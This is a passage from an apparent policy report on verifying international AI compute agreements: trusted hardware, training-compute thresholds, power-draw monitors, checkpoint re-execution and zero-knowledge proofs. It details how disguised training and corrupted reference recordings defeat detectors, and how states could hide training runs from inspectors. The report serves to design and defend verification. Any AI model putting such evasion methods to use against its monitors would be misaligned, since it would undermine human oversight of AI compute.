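FlexHEG depends on a processor that both states trust, but Cankaya recommends that researchers give building one a much lower priority. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip without changing its layout, by altering the chemical treatment of its silicon. This sabotage is very hard to detect, even with an electron microscope. Cankaya adds that nuclear arms controllers have tried for three decades to produce electronics that both sides trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple ones.

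The Oxford report is more hopeful about checking devices, as long as they stay outside the AI chip. These devices don't need the most advanced manufacturing, so the two states could make them in an older chip plant, with people from both sides watching for sabotage. But watching a production line provides weaker evidence than examining a finished 6502 chip, and a device that reads a modern server's traffic can't be nearly as simple as a 6502. Until someone shows otherwise, separate computers that check each other seem safer.

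### Could the rivals develop it together?

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares four areas of joint work and rates verification methods and shared protocols as less risky than shared infrastructure or joint testing of models. A verification method mostly confirms something a developer already knows, such as how much compute a training run used, so working on one is unlikely to make anyone's AI more capable.

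Cooperation still carries risks. Researchers may have to explain how their existing hardware works, and visits to a data centre may reveal its security systems. A partner could also hide a back door in the joint design and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the equipment in the open and offering large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw.

Rivals have let each other take measurements on their territory before. In August and September 1988, American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site in the Joint Verification Experiment. The two governments had argued for years about how to measure the size of underground tests, and the treaty they signed in 1974 to limit that size did not enter into force until 1990. Under the later Open Skies Treaty, countries flew over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed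 resolution, and the country below could inspect the aircraft first or supply its own.

An AI version could start with a model whose weights anybody can download. Each side could then attack the other's equipment without risking any secrets, much as the British and Norwegians practised on harmless sources. Researchers in the United States and China already collaborate more than those of any other two countries. Legal restrictions may be a greater obstacle. American export controls cover some encryption software, for example, so a joint project could need legal clearance before anyone shared code.

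### Months or years?

Published estimates of readiness seem far apart, partly because they refer to different things.

| Source | Main assumptions | How soon | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Verification for International AI Governance* | Training can spread over many small sites, algorithms improve fast, and treaties cover even secret military uses | Perhaps several months for devices outside the chips; up to five years of serious effort for rules on data-centre computing | Left open |
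| Baker and colleagues | States are determined to hide breaches, and only large-scale computing matters | Whistleblowing and interviews soon; technical methods after much more research | $120 billion if four million insecure chips need replacing, which separate devices might avoid |
| Scher and Thiergart | Governments have the political will to admit inspectors | Inspections almost at once; the best technical methods later | More intrusive access in place of missing technology |
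| Cankaya | Both states are expert hackers but want to avoid being caught, and guards watch the equipment | A target of weeks or months to deploy | A target of under 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, ideally under 1% |

Cankaya's figures are requirements for a design that nobody has built yet. The 800,000 chips in the earlier example are worth about $40 billion with their servers, so the limit would be $400 million at 1% or $4 billion at 10%. The Oxford report's "several months" covers only designing, building and installing the devices. The report says states could not verify rules on data-centre computing adopted today.

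There is little disagreement that the technology is not ready. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but they list trusted clusters among the infrastructure that still has to be built. Scher and Thiergart consider many of the ideal methods not yet feasible. The more serious dispute is over what to use in the meantime. Scher and Thiergart would let inspectors into the data centres, which is quick but exposes more operating detail. The Oxford report assumes that some sites will be too sensitive for ordinary openness, so its approach has to wait for equipment that protects secrets. A government that refuses to admit inspectors would face the same wait.

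Baker and colleagues describe a small pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran confidential safety evaluations on existing secure enclaves. The participants were on good terms, so the pilot did not test how well the enclaves would resist a hostile government.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that an operator could use proven technology, including data diodes, to build a data centre today that protects models from the most capable foreign governments. That is encouraging for the declaring state, which needs to protect its models. But a checking facility has to let in a rival's computers, whereas this kind of data centre has one owner who keeps everyone else out.

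At the *AViD Workshop 2026* in May, more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed how to produce trustworthy evidence about AI without unrestricted access to the weights. Cankaya's blog post *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes plans for small demonstrations that use off-the-shelf parts to combine network taps with secure checking clusters. The taps need the same protection from both sides as the clusters do, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a tap in which processors from each side check the hashes. The design is still schematic, and Cankaya writes that engineers have not yet tested whether its cross-checking works and withstands attack. One open question is how the device could safely raise an alarm if the two sides' processors disagreed.

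## Could a limit on the size of training runs be checked?

Two states could promise to report any training run that uses more than an agreed number of operations, say 10^26, or make the stronger promise not to start one. Checking is nearly the same for both promises, because each state has to establish that the other carried out no runs above the threshold except, under the weaker promise, those it reported.

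Governments have used training-compute thresholds in domestic rules. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on the makers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, as Kumar and Manning note in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, when there is no model to test. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using this number to first select models for notification and closer study, and basing decisions about safety measures on later tests.

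### What counts as one run

A leading model is trained in several stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict huge amounts of text. It then goes through reinforcement learning, where it attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever worked. Producing those attempts is inference, so a rule that counted only the computation used to adjust the weights would miss much of the computation used in training.

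A developer can also start a new run from the weights of an old one. Two consecutive runs of 6 × 10^25 operations produce a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, although neither run exceeds the limit. The agreement would therefore have to count all the operations used to train the finished model. Hashes of each run's starting and finishing weights, like those in a workload certificate, would let inspectors trace the model back through earlier runs to the random weights the first run started from.

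The two sides also have to define an operation. Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, can do at most 19.5 trillion operations a second with 32-bit numbers, 312 trillion with 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion with 8-bit integers. A limit that ignored the number format would count a low-precision 8-bit multiplication the same as a 32-bit one.

### From chips to operations

The basic estimate multiplies four numbers:

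operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Suppose 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, train a model for 90 days at 40% utilisation, meaning they achieve 40% of their peak speed in practice. Ninety days is 7.776 million seconds, so the run takes 10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10^6, or about 3.1 × 10^25 operations.

Inspectors can count the chips and the days, but utilisation depends on the software and on how the operator has divided up the work. If inspectors can only narrow utilisation to between 30% and 40%, the run could have used anywhere from 2.3 × 10^25 to 3.1 × 10^25 operations. The operator could then leave about 8 × 10^24 operations, a quarter of the run, unreported.

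A chip count alone is little help in checking the limit. If the 800,000 chips in the earlier example could all train one model at 40% utilisation, they would reach 10^26 operations in under four days. A state with that many chips always has the capacity to break the limit, so its rival needs to know what the chips were used for.

### A coil around the power cable

The amount of current a chip draws depends on the work it is doing. Training repeats the same cycle of calculation and adjustment thousands of times, while a chip serving users processes a prompt and then generates a reply piece by piece. A sensor on the power cable can detect these patterns without relying on anything inside the chip.

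Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on a single Nvidia H200. A Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable and senses changes in the current, took about 200,000 readings a second for a total of 23.4 hours. During that time, the chip idled, answered prompts, and trained a small model, both openly and under five kinds of disguise, such as alternating training with inference.

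Earlier detectors learned from labelled examples of training. Kimpson reports that Gargiulo and Kulp's detector was 97% accurate, but its detection rate fell to 48–88% when training was disguised in a way its examples didn't cover. Gargiulo and Kulp raised the rate back to at least 98% with a second test. Rahman and Tajdari's detector was 98% accurate, but Kimpson reports that its detection rate fell to 43% against an unfamiliar disguise. Kimpson's monitor learned only from recordings of permitted work, so it flags anything unlike them as suspicious. This suits a treaty, because inspectors can't collect examples of every trick a rival might invent.

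The monitor divides the recording into five-second windows and scores each for how unusual it looks. It raises an alarm when three of five consecutive windows score above a set level. It flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, disguised or not. On the main test day, it caught all 188 scored episodes of training hidden between stretches of inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

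These results depend on good reference recordings. The monitor needs one set to learn what permitted work looks like and another to set the alarm level, and both come from the chip that the declaring state controls.

| Reference recordings | What happened to detection | What inspectors would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | All 188 hidden episodes caught | Almost no false alarms |
| Idle time missing from both sets | The monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of idle time | That something was wrong |
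| Idle time missing only from the set the monitor learned from | All 188 episodes missed | Nothing |
| Training mixed into about 5% of the set that fixes the alarm level | The best-hidden training missed entirely | Nothing |

Constant alarms can therefore reveal an incomplete recording, but a corrupt one can leave a monitor that appears to work and detects nothing. Inspectors could test the monitor by running some training themselves. This would have exposed the failure in the third row, where the monitor flagged only 0.17% of openly run training, but not the one in the fourth, where it still flagged more than 99% of open training while missing the disguised kind. Kimpson concludes that inspectors have to witness the recordings, spread them over several days, and use test cases that closely resemble permitted work.

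The conditions in this experiment were far from those in a data centre. The model had 168 million weights, thousands of times fewer than a leading model has, and Kimpson tested no disguise designed specifically to evade the monitor. The 8.8 hours of permitted work included less than half an hour of inference. If 10,000 chips each had a monitor with the same false-alarm rate, inspectors would receive about 27,000 false alarms a day. They would need a way to combine the readings. Kimpson did not test one sensor on several chips.

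An alarm also shows only that the chip did something undeclared. Scientific calculations unrelated to AI kept the alarm on almost all the time. The method would work best at sites that a state has declared for inference only, where any training is a breach. At a site with a declared training run, inspectors already expect training and need to know how much took place.

### How much work a power meter can miss

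Every operation uses energy, so the electricity bill ought to limit the amount of computing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how tight that limit is. Their study, first released in October, starts from a simple model:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

Suppose the meter shows 300 watts, and 60 of those go to overhead, such as cooling and the power the chip draws when idle. That leaves 240 watts for computing. On an A100 doing 16-bit arithmetic, each operation uses between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the numbers it multiplies. The chip could therefore be doing anywhere from 110 trillion to 218 trillion operations a second at the same 300-watt reading. Across all number formats, the energy per operation varied about 25-fold.

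The calculation assumes, in the inspectors' favour, that the meter is accurate, that nobody has tampered with it, and that the declared work really took place. The remaining unknown is how much extra work the state could have done without the total looking too high.

Kimpson and colleagues express the answer as β, the largest amount of hidden work that the meter can't rule out, divided by everything the machine could have done in the declared format. Two things limit β. One is energy. Inspectors have to allow for the declared work having been expensive, so if it was cheap, the difference is available for hidden work, along with any uncertainty about the overhead. The other is machine time, since hidden work has to fit into whatever the declared work leaves free. If h is the share of capacity that the declared work takes up, the A100 measurements give:

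- energy limit: 2.14h + 0.26
- time limit: 2 × (1 − h)

The time limit includes a factor of 2 because hidden 8-bit work could run twice as fast as declared 16-bit work. More declared work can conceal more hidden work but leaves less time for it. The two limits meet at h = 0.42, where both equal 1.16. In the worst case, a trusted meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared format.

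That figure is probably too pessimistic. It assumes that the declared work, the overhead and the hidden work all used as little energy as possible at the same time, and the hidden operations that used the least energy were multiplications by zero, which compute nothing useful. But Kimpson and colleagues also ran honest and cheating schedules that used the same total energy, and the cheating ones hid up to 41% of capacity. The true worst case therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

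More information lowers the upper bound. The last column applies each bound to the earlier example, in which 10,000 chips at full capacity could perform 7.8 × 10^25 operations in 90 days.

| What inspectors know or assume, besides the power reading | β | Hidden operations not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 | 9.0 × 10^25 |
| The same, and that any hidden work is 16-bit | 0.66 | 5.1 × 10^25 |
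| The format, the chip's clock speed, and the energy the declared work costs when re-run | 0.34 | 2.6 × 10^25 |
| All of the row above, and that hidden work costs at least as much energy as two measured pieces of a real AI model | 0.071 | 5.5 × 10^24 |
| All of the row above, and that the chip was never cold | 0.059 | 4.6 × 10^24 |

The conversion is only illustrative, because it treats newer chips like A100s and a cluster as one large chip. Kimpson and colleagues leave open the bound for a whole data centre, since a state could choose how to spread its declared work across the machines. They also measured energy with the chip's own counter. An external meter would include cooling and other losses, which adds uncertainty.

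The third row is the hardest to achieve in practice. Re-running the declared work shows how much energy it uses at one clock speed, but the state may have used another, and no method of confirming the speed is ready for use. Without such a method, β stays at about 1. An antenna beside the rack might one day confirm the speed by picking up the clock's radio signal. For now, a power meter could reveal a hidden run much larger than the declared work, but it couldn't be used to enforce a precise limit.

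When the declared work takes up all of the machine's time, h is 1 and the time limit leaves no room for other work, whatever the meter reading. A state could therefore show that it had no room for a hidden run by accounting for nearly all of its chips' time, provided its rival could confirm that the declared work was real.

### Running parts of the training again

Re-execution, which means repeating part of a training run, is the most direct way to check a developer's account of that run. During training, developers regularly save checkpoints, which contain the weights and the other values needed to resume after a fault. Anyone with suitable chips and the same data and code can start from one checkpoint, repeat the next few steps, and see whether they produce the following checkpoint.

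For a training run in Guizhou, the procedure might look like this:

1. Before the run, the laboratory deposits hashes of the starting weights, the code and the training data in the order the model will see it.
2. Every five minutes during the run, it deposits a hash of the current weights and training state.
3. After the run, the American inspectors choose some of the five-minute segments at random.
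4. The laboratory brings the files for those segments to the checking facility, which confirms that they match the deposited hashes, repeats the training and reports whether the results agree.

As with the hashed chip register, the laboratory can't change its records once it learns which ones the inspectors want.

Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced the basic method in *Proof-of-Learning* in 2021 to settle disputes over who had trained a model. They argued that faking a chain of checkpoints should take at least as much computation as doing the training. But rounding differences between chips force a verifier to accept small mismatches, and in 2022 other researchers showed that a forger could exploit this tolerance to fake a chain with little computation.

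Yonadav Shavit adapted the idea to arms control in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). In his proposal, each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the weights in its memory. Inspectors later collect fingerprints from a sample of chips, and the developer has to produce a training record that explains each one. This addresses a weakness of proof-of-learning, which tests only the runs a developer admits to. However, inspectors must trust the software on the chips, which is difficult between rivals.

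*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a working system that lets cloud customers check fine-tuning. A customer who pays a company to fine-tune a model (train it further on specialised data) can't see the weights and has to trust that the company did the work. Doing all the training inside a secure enclave would remove the need for that trust, but training one small image model this way took 31 times as long.

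AFTUNE trains on ordinary chips and checks samples afterwards. It divides the run into blocks by time and by the model's layers, the successive stages that data passes through. A block might cover four layers over eight training steps. AFTUNE records and hashes what enters and leaves each block. Later, the customer picks blocks at random, and an enclave on the company's premises repeats them and returns only the result. The enclave can be too small to hold the whole model because it only needs room for a single block.

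This made training 11–28% slower for a model with 14 billion weights and 18–36% slower for one with 8 billion. Larger blocks slowed training less, but each took longer to check, up to about two minutes for the 14-billion model. The records for 2,048 training examples took up 130–300 gigabytes. Jin and colleagues calculate that a customer who checked 5% of the blocks would have a 99.3% chance of catching a company that skipped half the training. Small changes are harder to find. If the company tampered with a fifth of the weights at a single point in the run, checking 30% of the blocks would catch it only about half the time.

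A treaty would require more than AFTUNE offers. AFTUNE's customer supplies the training data, while a rival government would be seeing it for the first time. The system's results cover fine-tuning and inference on models far smaller than the leading ones, but not pretraining, which usually takes most of the compute. It also relies on enclaves and treats attacks on them as out of scope, so a treaty version would have to run in a facility that both states trust. Jin and colleagues tested whether tampering could hide among rounding errors, and found that in training it needed changes many times larger than the errors. But the tampering they tested was meant to plant unwanted behaviour in a model, not to forge a record of training that never happened.

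By a rough estimate, the cost of storage at full scale looks manageable. Suppose the model in the 90-day run has a trillion weights and a checkpoint needs 14 bytes for each. Each checkpoint would then take up 14 terabytes, and hourly checkpoints would total 30 petabytes. The hard disks would cost perhaps half a million dollars, compared with half a billion for the cluster. The laboratory could rebuild intermediate checkpoints when inspectors asked for them, as AFTUNE does, but the rebuilt files would have to match the original hashes exactly.

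Re-running the recorded work is slower. To have a 95% chance of catching a record that is false in 1% of its segments, inspectors would need to repeat about 300 segments, or 25 hours of the whole cluster's work. A checking facility with three racks of 72 similar chips each would take about seven weeks to do this. Inspectors could finish in days if they only needed to catch records with a larger share of false segments.

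### Too little work or too much?

AFTUNE's customers worry about getting less training than they paid for, while a rival government worries that a state has done more training than it reported. Re-execution directly detects missing training, since a state can't supply correct checkpoints for training it never did. It doesn't reveal a second model trained on other chips, or on the same chips at other times.

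Verifiers have to compare the records with the chips' total time. Re-running segments of the declared work also helps with this, because it shows how long the work should take. If the facility finds that a segment needs four minutes on the state's cluster and the state took five, a fifth of the time is unexplained. If this narrowed the estimate of utilisation from 30–40% to 38–40%, the amount that could go unreported in the example would fall from 8 × 10^24 operations to about 1.6 × 10^24. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable utilisation as an unsolved problem, so a range that narrow has not yet been shown to be achievable.

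They also list detecting code and data designed to fool re-execution. A state might declare work that really ran and produced the recorded results, but misstate its purpose. Re-running the work would confirm the results without revealing the real purpose. Inspectors would also need to examine the code and data, which is more intrusive.

These checks don't cover undeclared data centres. To check the limit there, the two states would have to rely on the chip count and the search for hidden sites. How hard that search is depends on where they set the limit.

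### Is 10^26 still the right number?

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of them had advanced the frontier. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms and says public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high. A treaty that limited runs to 10^26 operations would have allowed most of the year's Claude models, and a reporting rule at that level would not have covered them.

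A fixed threshold will limit AI capabilities less and less as training methods improve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two.

Governments could respond to more efficient training by lowering the threshold. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers since June 2026, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家 on remarks by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He accepts that the change might affect Anthropic more than most developers because the company believes its training is more efficient. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, a tenfold cut makes up for about 15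 months of progress. A treaty could schedule further cuts in advance, but the two governments would have to agree on how fast algorithms were improving while guessing about each other's secret methods.

Each cut to the limit also makes it easier to hide a run that exceeds it. The table shows how many chips a state would need to reach various limits in 90 days, assuming the speed and utilisation used above and 1.5 kilowatts per chip.

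| Limit (operations) | Chips needed | Power | Share of a stock of 800,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 48 megawatts | 4% |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 4.8 megawatts | 0.4% |
| 10^24 | 320 | 0.5 megawatts | 0.04% |

Satellites and chip registers have a reasonable chance of exposing a secret site with 32,000 chips, but very little chance of exposing one with 320, which would fit in a few rooms. The limit can therefore be lowered as algorithms become more efficient for perhaps two or three years before it reaches runs that nobody could reliably find. A cheat willing to train for longer would need even fewer chips.

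A low threshold also covers more ordinary work. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI warns that any fixed threshold will cover a growing number of models unless regulators raise it, which conflicts with the case for lowering it. The conflict is mild for a reporting duty, which requires some paperwork from developers. It is severe for a ban, which at 10^25 FLOP would stop many companies from doing work that was at the frontier as recently as 2024.

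In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the forum commenter backslashN called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute, because chips outside the monitored clusters may soon be enough to train dangerous models. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's statement covers most of its models and may not include the strongest. Nesov guesses that the first Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 operations and that matching it with the newest methods would still take about 10^26. If that is right, a limit of 10^26 operations still restrains the most capable models, but probably not for long. These are an outsider's guesses, and Anthropic has not published figures for individual models.

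OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. States could do the same. This would take better algorithms into account, but as Kaplan points out, pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve problems and write code. Inspectors would also have to test the model itself.

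*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's total compute that goes into making AI more capable, whatever the size of any single run. This would cover the many experiments that lead to better algorithms, which a limit on single runs does not. Companies would log all their chip-hours, sort them by purpose and publish the shares, and an outside auditor would check the result. In one example, the share for capabilities research falls from 66% to 20%. Dean and Larsen think robust auditing could keep the error to about 6%. That seems good enough for a company, but for a country with 800,000 chips, 6% is 48,000 chips, enough to do about 1.5 × 10^26 operations in 90 days.

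A limit on the size of training runs seems most useful as a threshold that triggers reports and tests and is lowered over time. A ban on runs above the limit, if meant to last a decade, would either stop restraining anyone or have to cover runs too small for inspectors to detect.

### What power readings and checkpoints reveal

A monthly electricity total for each site is grade 2 on the leak scale, or grade 3 if it shows when individual clusters were busy. The detailed current readings in Kimpson's experiment, about 35 gigabytes per chip per day, are much more sensitive. Kimpson and colleagues cite research in which observers worked out a model's architecture from a chip's magnetic emissions. The state would want the readings to go straight into a sealed device that scored each time window, deleted the raw data and passed on only the alarms.

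Checkpoints are clearly grade 4. A series of them, with the code and the ordered data, reveals the training method as well as the model. Re-execution requires all of this to be in the checking facility, so a leak would do more damage than the theft of a single model. If nothing leaks, the rival receives only hashes and a verdict, but a hash every five minutes still reveals when a run started, stopped and restarted after a fault. The laboratory could hide this by depositing hashes at the same rate when nothing was running, much as with the incident log.

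Laboratories generally keep the size of a training run secret from their competitors, and IT之家 reports that McCandlish expected the December disclosure to put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage. A rival that knows both a run's size and the finished model's abilities can estimate how good the laboratory's algorithms are. A treaty could require a state to disclose only whether a run exceeded the limit, which would be a grade 1 answer, but each time the limit fell, the answers would reveal the size of the state's largest runs a little more precisely.

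## Could mathematical proofs replace inspectors?

Re-running part of a training run requires a state to bring its weights, code and data to a room that both sides trust. A zero-knowledge proof would make the room unnecessary. The declaring state would do the calculation with its own computers and software, then send its rival the proof as a file. The rival could check the file on any computer and would learn only that one agreed statement about the secret data was true.

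Dong writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Tsinghua CISS) that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. It can do this for a single answer from a large model, but nobody is close to doing it for a whole frontier training run.

### A warhead and two detectors

In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a zero-knowledge test for nuclear warheads. The inspectors have one warhead they believe is real, perhaps because they picked it at random from a missile on duty, and want to know whether a second object matches it. The host sends a beam of neutrons through each object, and a detector behind the object counts the neutrons that get through.

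Suppose 300 neutrons pass through a real warhead at a certain spot. That number is secret because it reveals something about the design, so the host privately sets two detectors to start at 700 instead of zero. The inspectors then toss a coin to decide which detector goes behind which object. If both objects are real warheads, both detectors finish at 1,000, the total the two sides agreed beforehand (ignoring random variation), so an honest host can prove its claim.

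A false statement almost never passes repeated tests. If the second object is a dummy that lets 350 neutrons through, its detector finishes at 1,050 instead of 1,000. The host could start one detector at 650 to compensate, but half the time the coin toss would put that detector behind the real warhead, and the readings would be 950 and 1,050. The host's chance of passing 20 rounds is about one in a million.

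The inspectors also learn nothing else. In an honest test they see 1,000 whatever the secret number is, so they could have predicted the readings.

Proofs about computer calculations depend on a challenge that the prover can't predict. Most modern systems derive this challenge from a hash of everything the prover has written so far, which turns the proof into a file that anyone can check later. For AI, *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds a practical requirement that checking the proof should be much quicker than doing the calculation.

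### Turning a model into equations

Most of a model's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers, and checking the result takes much less computation than repeating it. Suppose a state claims that table A times table B equals table C, and each has 10,000 rows and columns. Repeating the work takes a trillion multiplications. A checker can instead pick a random list of 10,000 numbers, multiply B by the list and A by the result, and compare that with C times the list. This takes 300 million multiplications, and a wrong C will almost certainly give a different answer. Proof systems use a related check on tables that the checker never sees.

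The steps between the multiplications take more work to prove. A model also rounds numbers, takes exponentials and turns scores into proportions, which can't be done with simple addition and multiplication. For these steps, the prover has to show that each input and output appear together in an agreed table. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) counts about 700 billion of these look-ups for one text of 16,384 tokens (word fragments) passing through Qwen2.5-32B, a Chinese model with 32 billion weights. In the smaller models that Liang and colleagues measured, softmax, the step that turns scores into proportions, took 56–64% of the proving time.

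Rounding causes a different problem. AI chips round numbers as they calculate, so a total can depend on the order of addition. Proof systems use exact whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, as hours do on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 7 + 8 = 3, so a cheat could pass off a false sum as true unless the system also proves that no number got big enough to wrap. Developers of proof systems usually handle the mismatch with AI chips by making a whole-number copy of the model and proving claims about the copy.

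The copy behaves a little differently from the original. Solberg's copy of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Copies of two newer models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic. If a treaty set a pass mark for a safety test, and a model scored close to it, the copy might pass when the original would fail. The state could avoid this by giving the public the copy, though its quality would be somewhat lower.

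*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes checking random pieces of the original calculation and allowing for rounding error in each. Under the default settings, a provider that skipped just under half the work would still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the work would take 6.6 times as many samples. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (2026) develops a theory of proofs that tolerate inexact arithmetic, which may eventually lead to a better method.

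### From a thousand weights to 400 billion

In 2023, Sanjam Garg and colleagues generated a proof of training for a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, with about a thousand weights. A year later, Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang released zkLLM, which could generate a proof of a pass through a language model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports figures for a model with 7 billion weights.

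The largest model handled so far is Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion weights but uses about 16 billion for each token. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) announced FlashProve, the system that handles it, on 2 November and suggested that such proofs could help verify agreements on the pace of AI development. Solberg published Sable the same month.

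| System | What it proves | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues, 2023 | Training of a model with 1,000 weights | 10 minutes, after an hour of preparation | 350 MB | 30 seconds |
| Kaizen, 2024 | One training step of an image model with 10.1 million weights | 15 minutes | 1.6 MB | 0.13 seconds |
| zkLLM, 2024 | Inference, 7 billion weights | 6.5 minutes | 0.18 MB | 2.4 seconds |
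| zkLLMPoT, October 2026 | A test score on 512 tokens, 1.1–1.5 billion weights | 41–59 seconds | 18–21 MB | 0.4 seconds |
| FlashProve, November 2026 | The next token after a 1,024-token text, 400.7 billion weights | About 9 seconds per text, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB | – |
| Sable, November 2026 | Inference on 4,096 tokens, 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds | 141 MB | 19 seconds |

These results differ in ways the table doesn't show. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, so for now they suit models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof covers only one token of the answer. Liang and colleagues timed the main operations separately, on made-up numbers, and added the times.

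Software bugs are another risk. Solberg notes that FlashProve's designers proved the security of their method in Lean, a proof-checking language, but only tested the programs that carry it out. A bug in the program that checks proofs could make it accept a false one. Each state can at least write its own checking program and run it at home, and Sable's proofs can be checked on one ordinary processor. Neither state then has to trust the other's chips. *AViD Workshop 2026* identifies the need for that trust as a weakness of confidential computing.

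### The cost for a frontier model

Making a Sable proof takes 41–50 times as long as the inference it covers. Song puts FlashProve at 71–93 times, and *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports 70–95 times.

That much extra computation is manageable for a safety test. Suppose a frontier model uses 100 billion weights for each token and answers 10,000 questions at 4,000 tokens each. A model does roughly two operations per weight per token, so the test takes 2 × 10^11 × 4 × 10^7, or 8 × 10^18 operations. One chip with the speed and utilisation used earlier would need about 5.6 hours to run it. Producing the proof takes 80 times as much work, which a hundred chips could do in about four and a half hours, assuming the software scaled up without losing efficiency.

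A state that used 400,000 chips to serve a model to the public would need another 32 million to prove every answer, which is far too many. If it proved one answer in a thousand, chosen at random, it would need only 8% more chips.

Training is much harder to prove. If a proof took 80 times the original work, proving the 90-day run on 10,000 chips would take the same cluster about 20 years. Even 80 is optimistic, because training also has to work out how to adjust every weight. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) adds that training runs for a long time, often uses random numbers, and builds each step on the last. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) cites an estimate by Baker and colleagues that proving training takes about 500,000 times the original work. At that rate, proving the 90-day run would take the same cluster more than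 120,000 years.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would have the laboratory prove only samples of its computation. As with re-execution, the laboratory would deposit hashes before and during the run. An auditor would later choose which steps, and which numbers within them, the laboratory had to prove. A random sample of 4,605 numbers from a table has only about a 10^-20 chance of missing every error if 1% of the numbers are wrong, but it finds an error less than 0.5% of the time if only one in a million is wrong.

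They estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training, mostly to make the chips' results exactly repeatable. In June 2026, they thought a deployable proof of concept was about 36 months away, and they listed 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving backpropagation, the part of training that works out how to adjust the weights. They say nobody has done this for a model with a million weights or more. Kaizen's 10.1 million weights seem to contradict that, though that is still tiny by frontier standards. Their design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or models that, like Maverick, use only some of their weights for each token.

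Verification by mathematical proof also needs network taps. Without them, a laboratory could hash and prove a calculation it had made up for the auditor while its cluster ran a different one. The two states would therefore still have to build a tap that both trust.

Re-execution takes about as much computation as the work it repeats, which is far less than a mathematical proof requires, but the state must be willing to bring its files to a checking facility. Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* makes such facilities the tentative plan A and keeps proofs as plan B, in case proofs mature and become the better choice.

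### Narrow claims

Mathematical proofs are well suited to verifying claims about a known file. In Liang and colleagues' protocol, the two sides first agree on the type of test and the range of acceptable scores. The laboratory then hands over a fingerprint of its weights before the auditor chooses the questions, so it cannot train the tested model on them. Finally, the laboratory runs the test and proves the score.

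| Promise | What a proof could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Report all AI chips | The entries in a secret register add up to 800,000 | Whether the entries are true and complete |
| Keep training below a limit | The recorded steps of this run used fewer than 10^26 operations | Whether there were other runs |
| Test models before release | The model with this hash scored below 20% on these questions | Whether the test measures the danger |
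| Release only approved models | This answer came from the model with this hash | Where the unproved answers came from |

A state could train ten models and prove facts about only the least dangerous one. The proofs would be valid but would not reveal the other nine models. To find those, the checking state would have to go back to counting chips and searching for undeclared sites.

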